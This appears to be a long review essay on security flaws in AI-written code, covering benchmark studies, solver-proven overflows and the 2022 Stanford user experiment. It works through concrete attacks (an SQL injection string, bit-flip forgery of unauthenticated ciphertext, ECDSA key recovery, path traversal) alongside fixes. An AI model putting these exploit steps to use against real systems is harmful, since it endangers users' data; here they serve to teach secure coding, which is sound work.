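# Security flaws in AI-written code that developers accept without noticing

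## How a security flaw gets into working code and stays hidden

AI coding tools generate code from a request in plain language or from the lines a developer has already typed. The code often does what the developer asked for but also contains a mistake that an attacker can use, for instance to read other people's data. Because the code works, the developer may accept it and put it into use without noticing the mistake. Researchers have studied this by testing models on their own, giving developers tasks with and without an AI tool, auditing public code and live applications, and trying to trace published flaws back to the tools. These flaws are unintended. Attacks on the coding tools themselves, and models deliberately poisoned to write bad code, are a different subject.

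### Terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to do something the software should not allow. Many bugs, such as a misaligned button, are not vulnerabilities because they don't help an attacker. A latent flaw is a vulnerability that exists in code people already use but that nobody has yet found or exploited.

The American non-profit MITRE publishes the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of mistake. The similarly named Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public system for numbering individual cases of such mistakes in particular products.

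An advisory is a public notice that describes one vulnerability and usually its fix. A typical example, OSV's *GHSA-6mq3-xmgp-pjm5* (2026), concerns ZITADEL, software that handles logins. It gives a date, a severity score (4.3, or "medium") and a summary of the problem, which is that truncated access tokens still worked.

### Three flaws in code that works

Take an online shop that lets customers search their own past orders. The program builds a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, by joining pieces of text:

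```
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + user
        + "' AND product = '" + search + "'"
```

If the customer wiley searches for an umbrella, the database returns wiley's umbrella orders. Now suppose wiley types `name' OR 'a'='a` into the search box. The quotation mark after "name" ends the search text early, and the rest of the input becomes part of the command:

```
SELECT * FROM orders
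WHERE customer = 'wiley' AND product = 'name' OR 'a'='a'
```

SQL evaluates AND before OR, so a row now qualifies if it is wiley's order for "name" or if "a" equals "a". The second condition is true for every row, so wiley gets everyone's orders. In an injection attack like this, the database executes a user's input as a command instead of treating it as data. The attack string comes from MITRE's *CWE-89*, the catalogue entry for SQL injection, which also gives an input that deletes the table's contents on databases that accept several commands at once.

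The remedy is a prepared statement, in which question marks hold the places of the values:

```
run("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ? AND product = ?",
    [user, search])
```

The database receives the command and the values separately, so no value can change the command. When wiley enters the odd input, the database looks for a product with that name and finds none.

A functional test checks that code does what someone asked of it. Here the test would search for an umbrella and check that an umbrella comes back, and both versions would pass. A search for "O'Reilly" would expose the joined version, since the apostrophe breaks the query, but the tester has to think of trying it. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which one participant asked an AI tool for code to add a student to a database, received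 a query built from joined strings, and copied it into the answer.

Cryptographic misuse is harder to see, because the output looks like gibberish whether or not the protection is sound. This Python function encrypts a message with AES, a standard cipher, in what cryptographers call counter mode:

```
def encrypt(key, message):
    cipher = AES.new(key, AES.MODE_CTR)
    return cipher.nonce + cipher.encrypt(message)
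```

Counter mode uses the key and a fresh starting value (the nonce) to generate a stream of random-looking bits *k*. It combines this stream with the message *p* using XOR, written ⊕, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. The encrypted text is *c* = *p* ⊕ *k*, and the recipient recovers the message by computing *c* ⊕ *k* = *p*. An attacker who knows neither the key nor the stream can still replace *c* with *c* ⊕ *d*, for any pattern *d*. The recipient then computes (*c* ⊕ *d*) ⊕ *k* = *p* ⊕ *d*, so each bit the attacker flips in the encrypted text flips the bit in the same position in the message.

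Suppose the message is "PAY 100" and the attacker can guess this. In the usual encoding, the characters 1 and 9 differ by a single bit. If the attacker flips that bit in the fifth character of the encrypted message, it decrypts to "PAY 900" without an error.

Authentication is missing. An authenticated mode of AES, such as GCM or EAX, also computes a short tag from the key and the encrypted text. The recipient recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the two differ. Openwall (2026) carried a warning that two encryption libraries, aes-js and pyaes, offer no authenticated mode. Even with such a mode, the recipient can't check the message if the code leaves out the tag. Another participant in the experiment by Perry and colleagues received code that used EAX correctly but returned the encrypted text without the tag. The participant concluded that the tag was unnecessary and submitted the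 answer.

The obvious functional test encrypts a message, decrypts it and compares the result with the original. The two match because nobody tampers with the message in between.

The last example is a memory-safety flaw, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not. Such flaws are typical of the languages C and C++, where the programmer manages memory by hand. C marks the end of a piece of text with an extra zero byte, so "hello" takes up six bytes. The function `strlen`, however, counts only the five letters:

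```
char *copy = malloc(strlen(input));
strcpy(copy, input);
```

The first line reserves five bytes and the second writes six. The zero lands one byte past the end of the reserved space, in memory that may belong to something else. Static analysis, the automatic search of source code for known bad patterns, can catch this error. CodeQL's *No space for zero terminator*, which documents one such check, describes possible consequences ranging from a crash to the execution of an attacker's code. Reserving `strlen(input) + 1` bytes fixes the error.

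A test that copies "hello" and prints the copy will normally pass, because memory allocators tend to round requests up and the stray byte often falls into unused padding. In other versions of the mistake, the overflow happens only when the input is as long as the program allows. MITRE's *CWE-193*, the entry for off-by-one errors, shows a program that joins a first and last name of up to 20 characters each in a 40-character buffer, where names of ordinary length cause no trouble.

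All three tests pass because a functional test tries a few inputs that the tester picked, whereas security depends on every input an attacker might pick, including ones no honest user would enter. More tests of the same kind don't solve this, because somebody has to think of the hostile input, and anyone who can would probably have written the safe version in the first place.

In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) describe a student's function for printing an item on a shopping list that passed the basic tests but contained three separate CWE weaknesses. The worst was an out-of-bounds write, in which the function copied a product name of any length into a buffer whose 100-character limit was set near the top of the same file. Sandoval and colleagues find flaws in functions that pass their tests more worrying than flaws in broken ones, since people are more likely to deploy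 code that appears to work.

### How much of the code the developer reads

If tests miss these flaws, the remaining safeguard is a person who reads the code, and how much of it they read depends partly on the tool. AI assistants suggest or write code for a developer, either by completion or by chat. In completion, a suggestion appears in grey when the developer pauses, and the developer can press a key to accept it or keep typing to ignore it. The tool that Sandoval and colleagues built waited three quarters of a second and then offered at most 64 tokens, at about four characters each. That is a few lines of code, which the developer has at least glanced at.

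In a chat tool, the developer describes a task and gets back a whole function or file to paste in. The developer then has more code to read, but is less inclined to read it closely because they did not work out the steps themselves.

A coding agent edits files, runs commands and tests, and delivers a complete change with little step-by-step direction. The developer may read the change line by line, skim a summary, or only try out the program. Even if the agent keeps working until the functional tests pass, the code may still have security flaws, since all three flawed examples also pass such tests. The most extreme case is vibe coding, in which developers build software by instructing an AI in plain language and accept the code largely unread.

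### From written to attributed

A flaw has to pass through six stages before anyone can count it as a vulnerability that AI caused.

1. Written. A model produces the flawed code. Sandoval and colleagues give two reasons why this happens. Models learn from public code that contains mistakes, so they may suggest MD5, a broken method of scrambling passwords that old examples still use. And a line that is safe in one place can be dangerous in another, for instance when it writes to memory that the program has just released.
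2. Accepted. A developer keeps the code, perhaps with edits. A suggestion that the developer rejects or repairs goes no further.
3. Shipped. The code goes into software that people use. Only now is the vulnerability a latent flaw. A great deal of code, such as homework and abandoned prototypes, never gets this far.
4. Found. Someone notices the flaw, whether a researcher, a maintainer or an attacker. This can be slow work. Sandoval and colleagues judged automatic tools too unreliable for their purpose and read 58 student programs and five model-written ones by hand, which took 66 person-hours.
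5. Published. The finder or the maintainer issues an advisory or obtains a CVE number. A maintainer can also fix the flaw quietly, and then no public record exists.
6. Attributed to AI. Someone establishes that an AI tool wrote the flawed lines. That requires a surviving trace, such as a note in the commit, the recorded change that brought the code in. A CVE record has no standard field for the tool that wrote the code.

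Each kind of evidence covers only part of this path. Tests of models alone cover the first stage, and experiments with developers cover the first two. Audits of public repositories and running applications examine code at the third stage and find flaws directly. Attempts to trace CVEs back to AI tools start from the fifth stage and try to reach the sixth, so they miss any flaws that dropped out earlier. One kind of study can therefore find a high rate of flaws while another finds a low count.

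A flaw can go unnoticed for many years after the code ships. On 6 October 2026, a flaw in Cloak, an encryption library for the programming language Elixir, was assigned the number CVE-2026-95105. Cloak has the same weakness as the "PAY 100" example because it encrypts with AES in counter mode and adds no tag. According to the record in GCVE's *CWE-649*, which lists vulnerabilities of this type, an attacker who can write to the stored data and guess what a field contains, such as a user's role, can replace it with any value of the same length, and the application gets the forged value "with no error".

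The flaw affects Cloak from version 0.1.0-pre onward, and the package first appeared in September 2015, so the flaw had probably been in circulation for about eleven years. For most of that time, the same library also had an authenticated mode, which was added in January 2018 according to the project's change log, Cloak's *v1.1.4* (2024). DepScope's *cloak*, a page that rates the package for developers, lists no known vulnerabilities, calls the package "safe to use" and shows 48,773 downloads a week. A count of known vulnerabilities includes only published ones, so a zero isn't evidence that the code is safe.

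Publication can lag behind discovery too. GCVE also lists a ZITADEL flaw of the same type that became public on 4 September 2026 and got its CVE record a month later.

### Human code has the same flaws

Cloak predates AI assistants by years, and people have been making all three mistakes for decades. MITRE reports that in 2008 attackers broke into a large number of web servers with a single SQL injection string that worked against many different programs. Perry and colleagues cite earlier research in which 95% of Android applications contained vulnerabilities caused by misusing cryptographic functions.

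Developers were already accepting code from elsewhere before AI assistants existed. Perry and colleagues also cite a study that found snippets copied from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow in 15.4% of Android applications, and 97.9% of those applications had vulnerabilities.

To show that AI has made software less secure, we have to compare AI-written code with what people would have written for the same task without the tool, whether from scratch or with the help of a search engine. Finding flaws in AI-written code, even many, isn't enough. The comparison also has to include how much code people ship, as well as the number of flaws per line. If an assistant makes as many mistakes per line as a person does, but its users ship twice as many lines, they ship twice as many flaws.

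## What models write when no developer is involved

The simplest way for researchers to look for flaws in AI-written code is to give a model a programming task and check the code it writes. This method doesn't show whether a developer would have caught the flaws.

### Copilot in 2021

Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) ran the first systematic test in *Asleep at the Keyboard?* They studied GitHub Copilot, a code completion assistant released as a preview two months earlier.

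The researchers began with MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous types of weakness and kept the 18 that they could test on a short piece of code. For each type, they prepared three unfinished programs that broke off where the obvious next lines could contain the weakness. One program, a web page for unsubscribing from a mailing list, lacked the database query that removes the address. Copilot then supplied up to 25 completions for each program. The researchers discarded any that would not compile and searched the rest for the weakness in question, using CodeQL where it had a suitable check and otherwise reading the code themselves.

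Copilot produced 1,084 programs for these 54 scenarios, and 44% were vulnerable. In 24 of the scenarios, Copilot's top-ranked completion had the flaw. Two smaller sets, one with variations on a single database task and one with hardware designs, brought the totals to 89 scenarios and 1,689 programs. About 40% of all the programs were vulnerable.

Pearce and colleagues chose scenarios in which a naive answer could contain a flaw, so their 40% figure doesn't mean that 40% of all AI-written code is insecure. A lot of everyday code, such as a function that sorts a list of names, has no place for such a flaw. Estimating the rate for ordinary code would also require knowing what share of tasks could contain one, which they didn't measure. If that share were one in ten, and the other tasks produced no flaws, the 40% rate would fall to 4%.

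The average also depends on which weaknesses the scenarios covered. Only 19% of completions were vulnerable to cross-site scripting, where a web page runs code that a visitor typed in. The rate was 60% for path traversal, where a visitor requests a file outside the permitted folder. In the three scenarios about null pointers, 58 of 66 programs were vulnerable, usually because they used memory without checking that the system had granted it.

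Other choices lowered the figure. The researchers looked only for the one weakness that each scenario targeted, so if a login page was open to SQL injection and also stored passwords badly, they did not count the second flaw. They marked a program safe if Copilot built a dangerous query but stopped before sending it to the database. They did not test whether the code worked, so some of the vulnerable programs may have been useless.

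I think the variations on the database task are more informative than the average because they changed one thing at a time.

In the original version, 6 of 25 completions were vulnerable to injection. When the file already contained another database function, the flaw appeared in none of 18 completions if that function's query was safe and in 17 of 18 if it was unsafe. Copilot generated whatever best matched the code above it, so a flawed code base led to more flawed code. A comment asking for the function "in a secure manner" didn't help, with 10 of 25 completions vulnerable, but the samples are too small to show that the comment made things worse.

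### Why later scans give higher rates

Other researchers later rewrote the scenarios as requests in plain language. In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026), of Carleton University in Canada, gave 81 of these requests to seven tools, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Google Gemini. They asked for Python each time and got 567 pieces of code. Depending on the tool, between 73% and 90% of these had at least one flaw.

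That is about twice the Copilot figure, but the two aren't directly comparable, because Morkonda and colleagues checked every piece of code for all twelve types of weakness they studied, whereas Pearce and colleagues checked for one. A single common habit could therefore make a large part of the sample count as flawed, and switching on debug mode in Flask, a popular framework for Python web applications, did so. Of the 995 flaws, 381 exposed sensitive information, and 69% of those came from code that switched on debug mode. Debug mode provides a console that can run code from the browser. This is useful on a developer's own machine but disastrous on a public server, so the harm depends on whether anyone switches it off before release. Amazon's CodeWhisperer never switched it on, and had the lowest share of flawed code.

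The choice of detector also affects the results. CodeQL found no instances of six of the twelve weaknesses, so the team used GPT-4o to look for them. GPT-4o supplied 436 of the 995 findings and was also one of the seven tools under test.

Some details suggest that particular insecure practices become less common over time. In 2021 Copilot frequently suggested MD5 for hashing passwords, but Morkonda and colleagues found no code that used it. Many tools used SHA-256 instead, which is sound for other purposes but so fast that an attacker who steals the database can guess passwords quickly.

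Ordinary tasks make a better test than ones that invite flaws. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Kahn and Hastings, 2026) used three jobs an office worker might automate: collecting prices from a website, sending templated emails and sorting files. ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Gemini each wrote a script for every job, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reviewed all nine. It found vulnerabilities in every script. However, it had been told to list no more than five problems per script and listed exactly five for each, so the total of 45 doesn't show how common flaws are. The list even included dead code, meaning lines that never run.

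Studies using other tasks and detectors give lower rates. In *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, Livshits (2026) cites work by Yan and colleagues in which the rate ranged from 9.8% to 42.1% across models.

None of these rates has a human baseline, but Livshits also describes a study by Chong and colleagues that included one. They compared C code from GPT-4o with human solutions to the same problems. Static analysis found 11.2% more security issues in the model's answers to programming puzzles and 7.1% more in its implementations of standard algorithms, a much smaller gap than readers might expect from the rates above.

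*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) summarises a study in which Asare and colleagues gave Copilot the context in which human developers had introduced real vulnerabilities in C and C++. Copilot reproduced the flawed code more often than the later fix, but not every time. This doesn't show that Copilot is safer than people, because the researchers picked only cases in which a person had made the mistake, so the human failure rate was 100% by design.

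### Running the attack

A scan can flag code that no attacker could exploit, and it can't tell whether the code does its job. A program that refuses every request is very secure but useless, and a model could improve its security score by writing more programs like that.

Newer benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models, avoid both problems by running the code. *BAXBENCH* (2025) contains 392 tasks in which a model writes the back end of a web application, the part that runs on the server. They cover 28 applications, each in 14 programming frameworks. One application is a calculator that receives a sum as text and returns the answer. The shortest way to write it in Python is this:

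```
result = eval(text)
```

The functional test sends "3 + 4 - 2" and expects 5, which this line returns. But `eval` executes any Python expression, so the benchmark also sends a command to print a marker word. If the word comes back, the server has executed an outsider's code, and the program fails the security test despite passing the functional one.

Across the benchmark, such attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs. The newest models tested, o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, date from late 2024 and early 2025.

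A successful attack leaves little doubt that the flaw is real, but a program that withstands the benchmark's attacks may still be open to one that the benchmark doesn't include. Livshits makes the same point about automated attackers in general, noting that when they fail to find an exploit, it is often only because the search did not reach it. The true share of insecure programs could therefore be higher than half.

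SusVibes and SecureVibeBench extend this joint scoring of function and security to coding agents, which have to add features to existing projects from real software repositories. Kadam reports that most of the working solutions in the original SusVibes study were insecure, even when the request included hints about the vulnerability. In SecureVibeBench, even the best agent produced few solutions that were both correct and secure.

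In a more recent single-author review, published in October 2026, Kadam also re-tested thirteen current models and found that frontier agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten SusVibes tasks. This figure isn't directly comparable to the half reported in *BAXBENCH* because the two have different denominators.

Let *F* be the share of tasks on which an agent produces working code, and *S* the share on which that code is also secure. The four in ten is *F* − *S*, a share of all tasks, while the half in *BAXBENCH* is (*F* − *S*)/*F*, a share of the working programs only. If an agent solved 80% of the SusVibes tasks, then 0.4/0.8, or half, of its working solutions would be insecure. If it solved 60%, the insecure share would be two thirds. Since *F* can't exceed 1, the insecure share of working code must be at least about 40%.

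The share of working programs that are insecure is the relevant measure for someone who keeps any program that works. That share can stay the same while the number of hidden flaws grows. Suppose half of a model's working programs are insecure, and the model improves from solving 40% of tasks to solving 80%. The share of tasks that end in working but insecure code then doubles, from 20% to 40%. Before the improvement, many of those programs would have failed visibly, and nobody would have used them.

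Models have become much better at writing code that works. Kadam reports a top score of 97% in September 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of changes to real repositories, although OpenAI had stopped using the benchmark in February because models had probably seen some of its contents. Security has improved too, and the more capable of the thirteen models generally wrote more secure code, but the SusVibes result shows that the improvement is far from complete.

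Companies that sell code scanners publish their own figures, and they benefit when those figures are alarming. According to Kadam, one such company, Sonar, reported that a newer model passed more functional tests on a set of Java assignments but made more severe mistakes. Kadam treats this as background rather than evidence, which seems right.

Whether code is tested with scans or attacks also affects how well remedies appear to work. Kadam compared published techniques for improving generated code and found that those aimed at security reduced scanner warnings far more often than they increased the share of programs that both worked and were secure.

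### Flaws proven with a solver

In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) used mathematical proof to seek stronger evidence than a scan provides. They wrote 500 requests for security-sensitive code and sent each one to seven models, which produced 3,500 programs. Blain and Noiseux, who founded the company Cobalt AI, checked the programs with their own tool, COBALT.

COBALT first searches for suspicious patterns. Where it can, it then translates the conditions for a failure into a formula and passes this to Z3, a solver. A solver is a program that looks for values that make a formula true. This line of C, which reserves memory for *n* whole numbers, was a typical case:

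```
int *buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

Each number takes up four bytes, so the program needs 4*n* bytes. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, a result that reaches 2³² wraps round and starts again from zero. COBALT in effect asks Z3 whether any *n* makes the wrapped result smaller than *n* itself. One answer is *n* = 2³⁰ + 1:

4 × (2³⁰ + 1) = 2³² + 4, which wraps round to 4.

The program reserves four bytes, enough for one number, and may then try to store more than a billion numbers. This is a memory-safety flaw like the missing zero byte, but on a far larger scale. Checking that *n* is small enough before multiplying prevents it.

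COBALT flagged 55.8% of the programs. Z3 confirmed 1,055 findings, or about 30 for every 100 programs, and the rest were based only on pattern matching. The share flagged was 87% for requests involving integer arithmetic and 25% for cryptography. GPT-4o had the highest overall rate, at 62.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the lowest, at 48.4%. All seven models were older or cheaper ones, and Blain and Noiseux left more capable models to future work.

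"Proven" here means only that Z3 has shown that some value of *n* satisfies the formula. An attacker may not be able to supply that value, since another function in a complete application may limit *n* to 100. The formula also assumes 32-bit arithmetic. On an ordinary 64-bit computer, C carries out this particular multiplication with 64 bits, so the result does not wrap round and the program requests about four gigabytes for the same *n*.

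Blain and Noiseux built attacks for seven of their findings, and six worked. Four caused memory errors, one recovered a weak password and one extracted a test database through SQL injection. A safeguard in Python blocked the seventh. Some of the flaws are therefore real, but the authors selected the seven cases, so the success rate is weak evidence about the other findings.

They also ran CodeQL on 90 programs from an earlier, smaller set whose flaws a solver had proven, and it flagged none. They conclude that CodeQL can't detect this kind of flaw, since it looks for a path from an attacker's input to the dangerous line. But a short program with no such path might also be harmless as it stands. In addition, 22 of the 90 were in Python, where integers grow as needed and don't overflow. The proofs for those programs must use some other formula, but the paper's description of its method gives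 only the one for overflow.

### The gap between writing and reviewing

One experiment in *Broken by Default* used the same earlier set, which came from 50 requests to five models. Blain and Noiseux took the programs that a solver had proven vulnerable and asked the model that wrote each one to review its security. One review timed out. In 70 of the other 89 (78.7%), the model identified its own code as vulnerable. Mistral Large did so in 17 of 17 reviews and GPT-4o in 12 of 18.

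Blain and Noiseux infer that models have the relevant knowledge but don't apply it unless asked. Other evidence supports this. When Morkonda and colleagues asked for a function to check whether a web address responds, IBM's watsonx wrote seven lines that passed the address straight to the operating system, so an attacker could append a command. When they added an instruction to "validate and sanitize the input", it wrote 36 lines with proper checks. Khoury and colleagues, whom Kadam cites, found that ChatGPT could point out potential vulnerabilities but often wrote code that did not withstand attack.

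Reminding models about security removed few of the flaws, so the lack of a reminder can't be the whole explanation. Blain and Noiseux repeated the 50 requests with instructions to follow good security practice and guard against integer overflow. The average rate of flagged programs fell only from 64.8% to 60.8%. Results improved modestly for passwords and cryptography but barely at all for memory allocation, even though the instructions named the mistake to avoid there. The hints in SusVibes were similarly ineffective.

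These results fit a different explanation, that models lack some of the skill needed to write secure code. Finding a flaw in a finished program is easier than avoiding every flaw while making the program work. A reviewer can concentrate on one suspicious line, and the request for a review suggests that there is something to find. Blain and Noiseux suspect that the training data is partly responsible, because most public C code doesn't check for overflow before it reserves memory.

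The paper reports no trial of COBALT on code that experts had confirmed as safe, so the reminder test may understate how well the reminder works. If a model responded to the reminder by limiting *n* in a way that COBALT did not recognise, the program would still count as flawed.

The review test also contains no safe code, and the omission is more serious there. A model that called every program vulnerable would have scored 89 out of 89. This is a realistic worry, since the nine office scripts drew five complaints each. To establish that models can recognise the flaws, Blain and Noiseux would have had to mix in safe versions of the same programs and count the false alarms. Subtracting the 55.8% from the 78.7% would not give the size of the gap either, because the two figures come from different sets of requests and partly different models.

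Letting a model act on its own review is a more direct way to distinguish between the explanations. If the model has the knowledge and only needs prompting to use it, the revised code should be clearly better. In the study that Livshits describes, Chong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to repair its own code. The results were inconsistent, and new vulnerabilities frequently appeared in code that had been safe. Kadam compared self-revision and a separate AI reviewer with a cruder method, which generates several programs and keeps the one that ranks best, based partly on an automatic scan. With the same number of calls to the model, the cruder method did as well or better in at least 13 of 16 comparisons, on measures that included working exploits from *BAXBENCH*. So a model's review of its own code may well contain useful warnings, but models appear to be only partly able to turn those warnings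 into secure code.

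## The Stanford experiment of 2022: less secure code, more confidence

Tests of a model on its own leave out the developer and rarely include a human baseline. In 2022 Perry and colleagues at Stanford University ran a randomised experiment that addressed both gaps. They gave an AI assistant to some participants but not others, and compared the security of the two groups' code. They knew of only one earlier controlled experiment on the question, by Sandoval and colleagues at New York University, which used a weaker model and only the language C.

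The Stanford assistant used codex-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT. The model was trained to continue text, mostly on public code, and little of its training data resembled instructions such as "write a function that..." The findings are about this model and how people worked with it.

### Participants and tasks

Perry and colleagues recruited 54 people from two large US universities and four companies, and gave each a $30 gift card. Seven quit or failed a check of whether they could read a simple loop. Of the 47 who remained, 66% were undergraduates, 19% were graduate students and 15% were professionals.

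The researchers randomly assigned 33 participants to the assisted group and 14 to the control group. They chose an uneven split partly because they also wanted to observe how people used the assistant. About three in ten participants in each group had taken a computer security class.

Everyone had up to two hours and could search the web. The assisted participants also had a panel where they could send requests to Codex and copy the results into their own code. The instructions described the problems as "security-related", so participants had some reason to think about attackers. The researchers scored five tasks:

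- encrypt and decrypt a text with a given key, in Python
- sign a message with a given key for ECDSA, a standard method of digital signature, in Python
- open a file, but only if it is inside the directory `/safedir`, in Python
- add a name and an age to a database table, in JavaScript
- turn a whole number into text with commas, so that 7000000 becomes "7,000,000", in C

In a sixth task, participants had to write code that displays a user's input in a browser window. The researchers dropped this task because the wording was too vague, and many participants had written code that only opened a pop-up box.

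Two raters graded every answer on whether it worked and whether it was secure. Their agreement on security ranged from 0.68 to 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the researchers also watched all the screen recordings to see whether each mistake came from the assistant, the web or the participant.

The published results are percentages. They convert to the following numbers of people, which add up to 33 and 14 for every task:

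| Task | Group | Secure | Partly secure | Insecure | Could not be graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Assisted | 7 | 5 | 17 | 4 |
| | Control | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Signing | Assisted | 1 | 20 | 0 | 12 |
| | Control | 3 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Directory | Assisted | 4 | 4 | 24 | 1 |
| | Control | 4 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Database | Assisted | 12 | – | 12 | 9 |
| | Control | 7 | – | 3 | 4 |
| C | Assisted | 7 | 10 | 11 | 5 |
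| | Control | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 |

Most answers in the last column were blank or did not run. For the C task, "partly secure" combines three of the researchers' categories for lesser mistakes.

### Encryption

Only 21% of the assisted participants encrypted the text securely, compared with 43% of the control group. The gap was wider for plainly insecure answers, which used an unsafe cipher, mode or library. Of the 33 assisted participants, 17 submitted such an answer, compared with 2 of the 14 in the control group.

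Lecture slides by Perry and colleagues show how this could happen. A user pasted in the wording of the task, and Codex returned a function that worked in essence like this:

```
def encrypt(text, key):
    out = ""
    for i in range(len(text)):
        out += chr(ord(text[i]) ^ ord(key[i % len(key)]))
    return out
```

In Python, `^` means XOR. The function XORs each character of the text with a character of the key, and repeats the key when it runs out. Each encrypted character is *c* = *p* ⊕ *k*, where *p* is the original character and *k* is the key character, so anyone who can guess part of the message can recover the matching part of the key by computing *c* ⊕ *p* = *k*. An attacker who correctly guesses that a letter begins "Dear customer" learns the first 13 characters of the key. If the key is 16 characters long, the attacker can then read 13 of every 16 characters in the rest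 of the letter.

Running the function a second time restores the original text, so the code passes the obvious test. Participants with the AI assistant were significantly more likely than the control group to submit a trivial cipher like this.

### Participant 1008 and the signing task

One of the 33 assisted participants (3%) signed the message securely, compared with 3 of the 14 controls (21%). The most common mistake was using a poor source of random numbers, which came from the choice of library.

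Randomness matters here because of how ECDSA works. The signer holds a private key *d* and picks a new secret number *k* for each message. The signature consists of two numbers, *r*, which depends only on *k*, and

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *n*,

where *h* is a number computed from the message and *n* is a public constant. Anyone who receives the signed message knows *r*, *s*, *h* and *n*. If they can also guess *k*, they can rearrange the equation to get the private key:

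*d* = *r*⁻¹(*sk* − *h*) mod *n*.

They can then sign anything in the owner's name.

Participant 1008 in the study by Perry and colleagues asked the assistant for a signing function and received one that was correct but insecure. It also lacked an import statement, the line that loads a library. When the code failed to run, the participant identified the missing library, ecdsa, from the error messages and added it. The participant then wrote tests to check that the function worked and submitted the answer when they passed.

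Participant 1008 took more care than someone who pastes code without checking it. But a correctness test can't detect a guessable *k*, since a signature made with one verifies like any other. The ecdsa library's documentation includes a security warning. According to the lecture slides, control participants visited the documentation, whereas assisted participants relied on Codex.

Participant 1008 was also experienced, having programmed for 44 years. Only one participant had more experience. That person had programmed for 48 years, held a doctorate and had taken a security class, but submitted the encryption function without its authentication tag.

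The randomness flaw was about equally common in both groups' signing code, appearing in 20 of the 33 assisted answers (61%) and 9 of the 14 control answers (64%). The assisted group had a lower share of secure answers (3% against 21%) mainly because 12 of its answers could not be graded. Code that doesn't run never becomes a latent flaw, so the gap doesn't show that the assistant led more people to write flawed signing code.

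### Participant 1004 and the restricted directory

On the directory task, 12% of assisted participants and 29% of controls wrote a secure function. Participant 1004, a graduate student with 12 years of programming behind him, first asked the assistant for a function that takes a path and returns the file. That worked. He then added an instruction not to open the file if it was outside `/safedir`, and the assistant supplied a check of this kind:

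```
def open_safe(path):
    if not path.startswith("/safedir"):
        return None
    return open(path)
```

He accepted it. The code correctly returns nothing for a path such as `/home/notes.txt`, but there are two ways around the check. In a path, `..` means "go up one level", so `/safedir/../home/notes.txt` starts with `/safedir` but leads outside it. The other way is a symbolic link, a directory entry that points to a file somewhere else. With one, `/safedir/report` could open a password file even though nothing in its name looks odd.

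The fix is to convert the path to its true location, which programmers call canonicalising it, and then check whether that location is inside the directory. Participants who got this right either already knew the technique or found it while searching the web.

Participant 1004 had thought about security, because the task required it, and had explicitly asked for the restriction. The assistant followed the request literally, and the participant would have needed to know about symbolic links to notice what was missing. The researchers traced a mistake with symbolic links to the assistant in 73% of assisted answers, and to other sources in another 15%. These figures don't show that the assistant caused all those mistakes, since half of the control group also wrote an insecure function.

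### The database and C tasks

On the database task, 36% of assisted participants wrote a secure function, compared with 50% of controls. Another 36% of assisted participants wrote code vulnerable to SQL injection, because Codex tended to build the query by joining strings. The published figures for the control group are inconsistent, which affects the statistics, as discussed below.

Participants took about 31 minutes on the C task, compared with 11 to 14 on each of the others, and the results were mixed. Seven of 33 assisted answers were fully secure, compared with 2 of 14 in the control group, while 33% of assisted answers and 43% of control answers fell into the worst category. Codex was weak at C and often produced JavaScript or Go instead.

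Participant 1045, who had been programming for a year, first got JavaScript from the AI assistant, so she added "function in c" to her request. The next version left out the commas she needed, so she added "with commas" and got a function that worked. Her tests missed three problems. The function did not check whether the library functions it called had failed, its buffer had no room for the final zero byte, and it could overflow.

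Perry and colleagues found that integer overflows were significantly more common with the assistant. In their slides, they trace one overflow to code from Codex that multiplied negative numbers by −1 and treated the result as positive. A 32-bit integer runs from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so the lowest value has no positive counterpart. Multiplying it by −1 typically wraps round to the same negative number. Tests with other negative numbers, such as −5 or −7,000,000, will not reveal the error.

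### Confidence and trust

Participants also rated their agreement that they had solved each task securely, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The assisted group's average was higher than the control group's on all five tasks. This finding is the basis for the common summary that AI assistants make people write worse code with more confidence.

Among assisted participants, those with insecure answers also trusted the assistant more. On the directory task, their average agreement with the statement that they trusted the AI to produce secure code was 4.0, compared with 1.5 for those with secure answers. On the signing task, the averages were 3.5 and 1.0. One participant, who reported being very weak at JavaScript, said, "I trusted the machine to know more than I did".

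These contrasts are striking, but they come from few participants. Four assisted participants solved the directory task securely, so the 1.5 averages at most four ratings. The 1.0 for signing is one person's rating. Perry and colleagues report that, among participants whose encryption was insecure, the assisted ones rated the security of their solutions at 3.5 and the controls at 2.0, but that group included only two controls.

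Comparing only the people who got a task wrong has a further problem. Random assignment makes the two whole groups comparable, which supports the finding about overall confidence, but it doesn't ensure that subgroups formed afterwards by performance are comparable. Likewise, low trust may not have produced secure answers. A participant who already knew about symbolic links could see that the assistant's check was inadequate, and would then have written a secure answer and had little trust in the assistant.

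Not everyone with a flawed answer was confident in it. According to an earlier draft of the paper, assisted participants whose database query was vulnerable to injection rated its security at 2.7 on average, below the neutral 3 and the 3.4 from those whose query was safe. Some of them apparently suspected a problem and submitted the code anyway.

### What participants with secure answers did differently

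Perry and colleagues measured how much each submitted answer differed from the most similar output Codex had given that participant. Of the secure answers, 87% differed substantially, while insecure and partly secure answers varied widely in how much they differed. They suggest that users may need to make informed changes to Codex's output to reach a secure solution.

That is plausible, but the measure can't distinguish people who repaired the assistant's code from people who ignored it and wrote their own, because both end up with code far from anything Codex produced. The 87% therefore doesn't show that editing AI-written code tends to make it safe.

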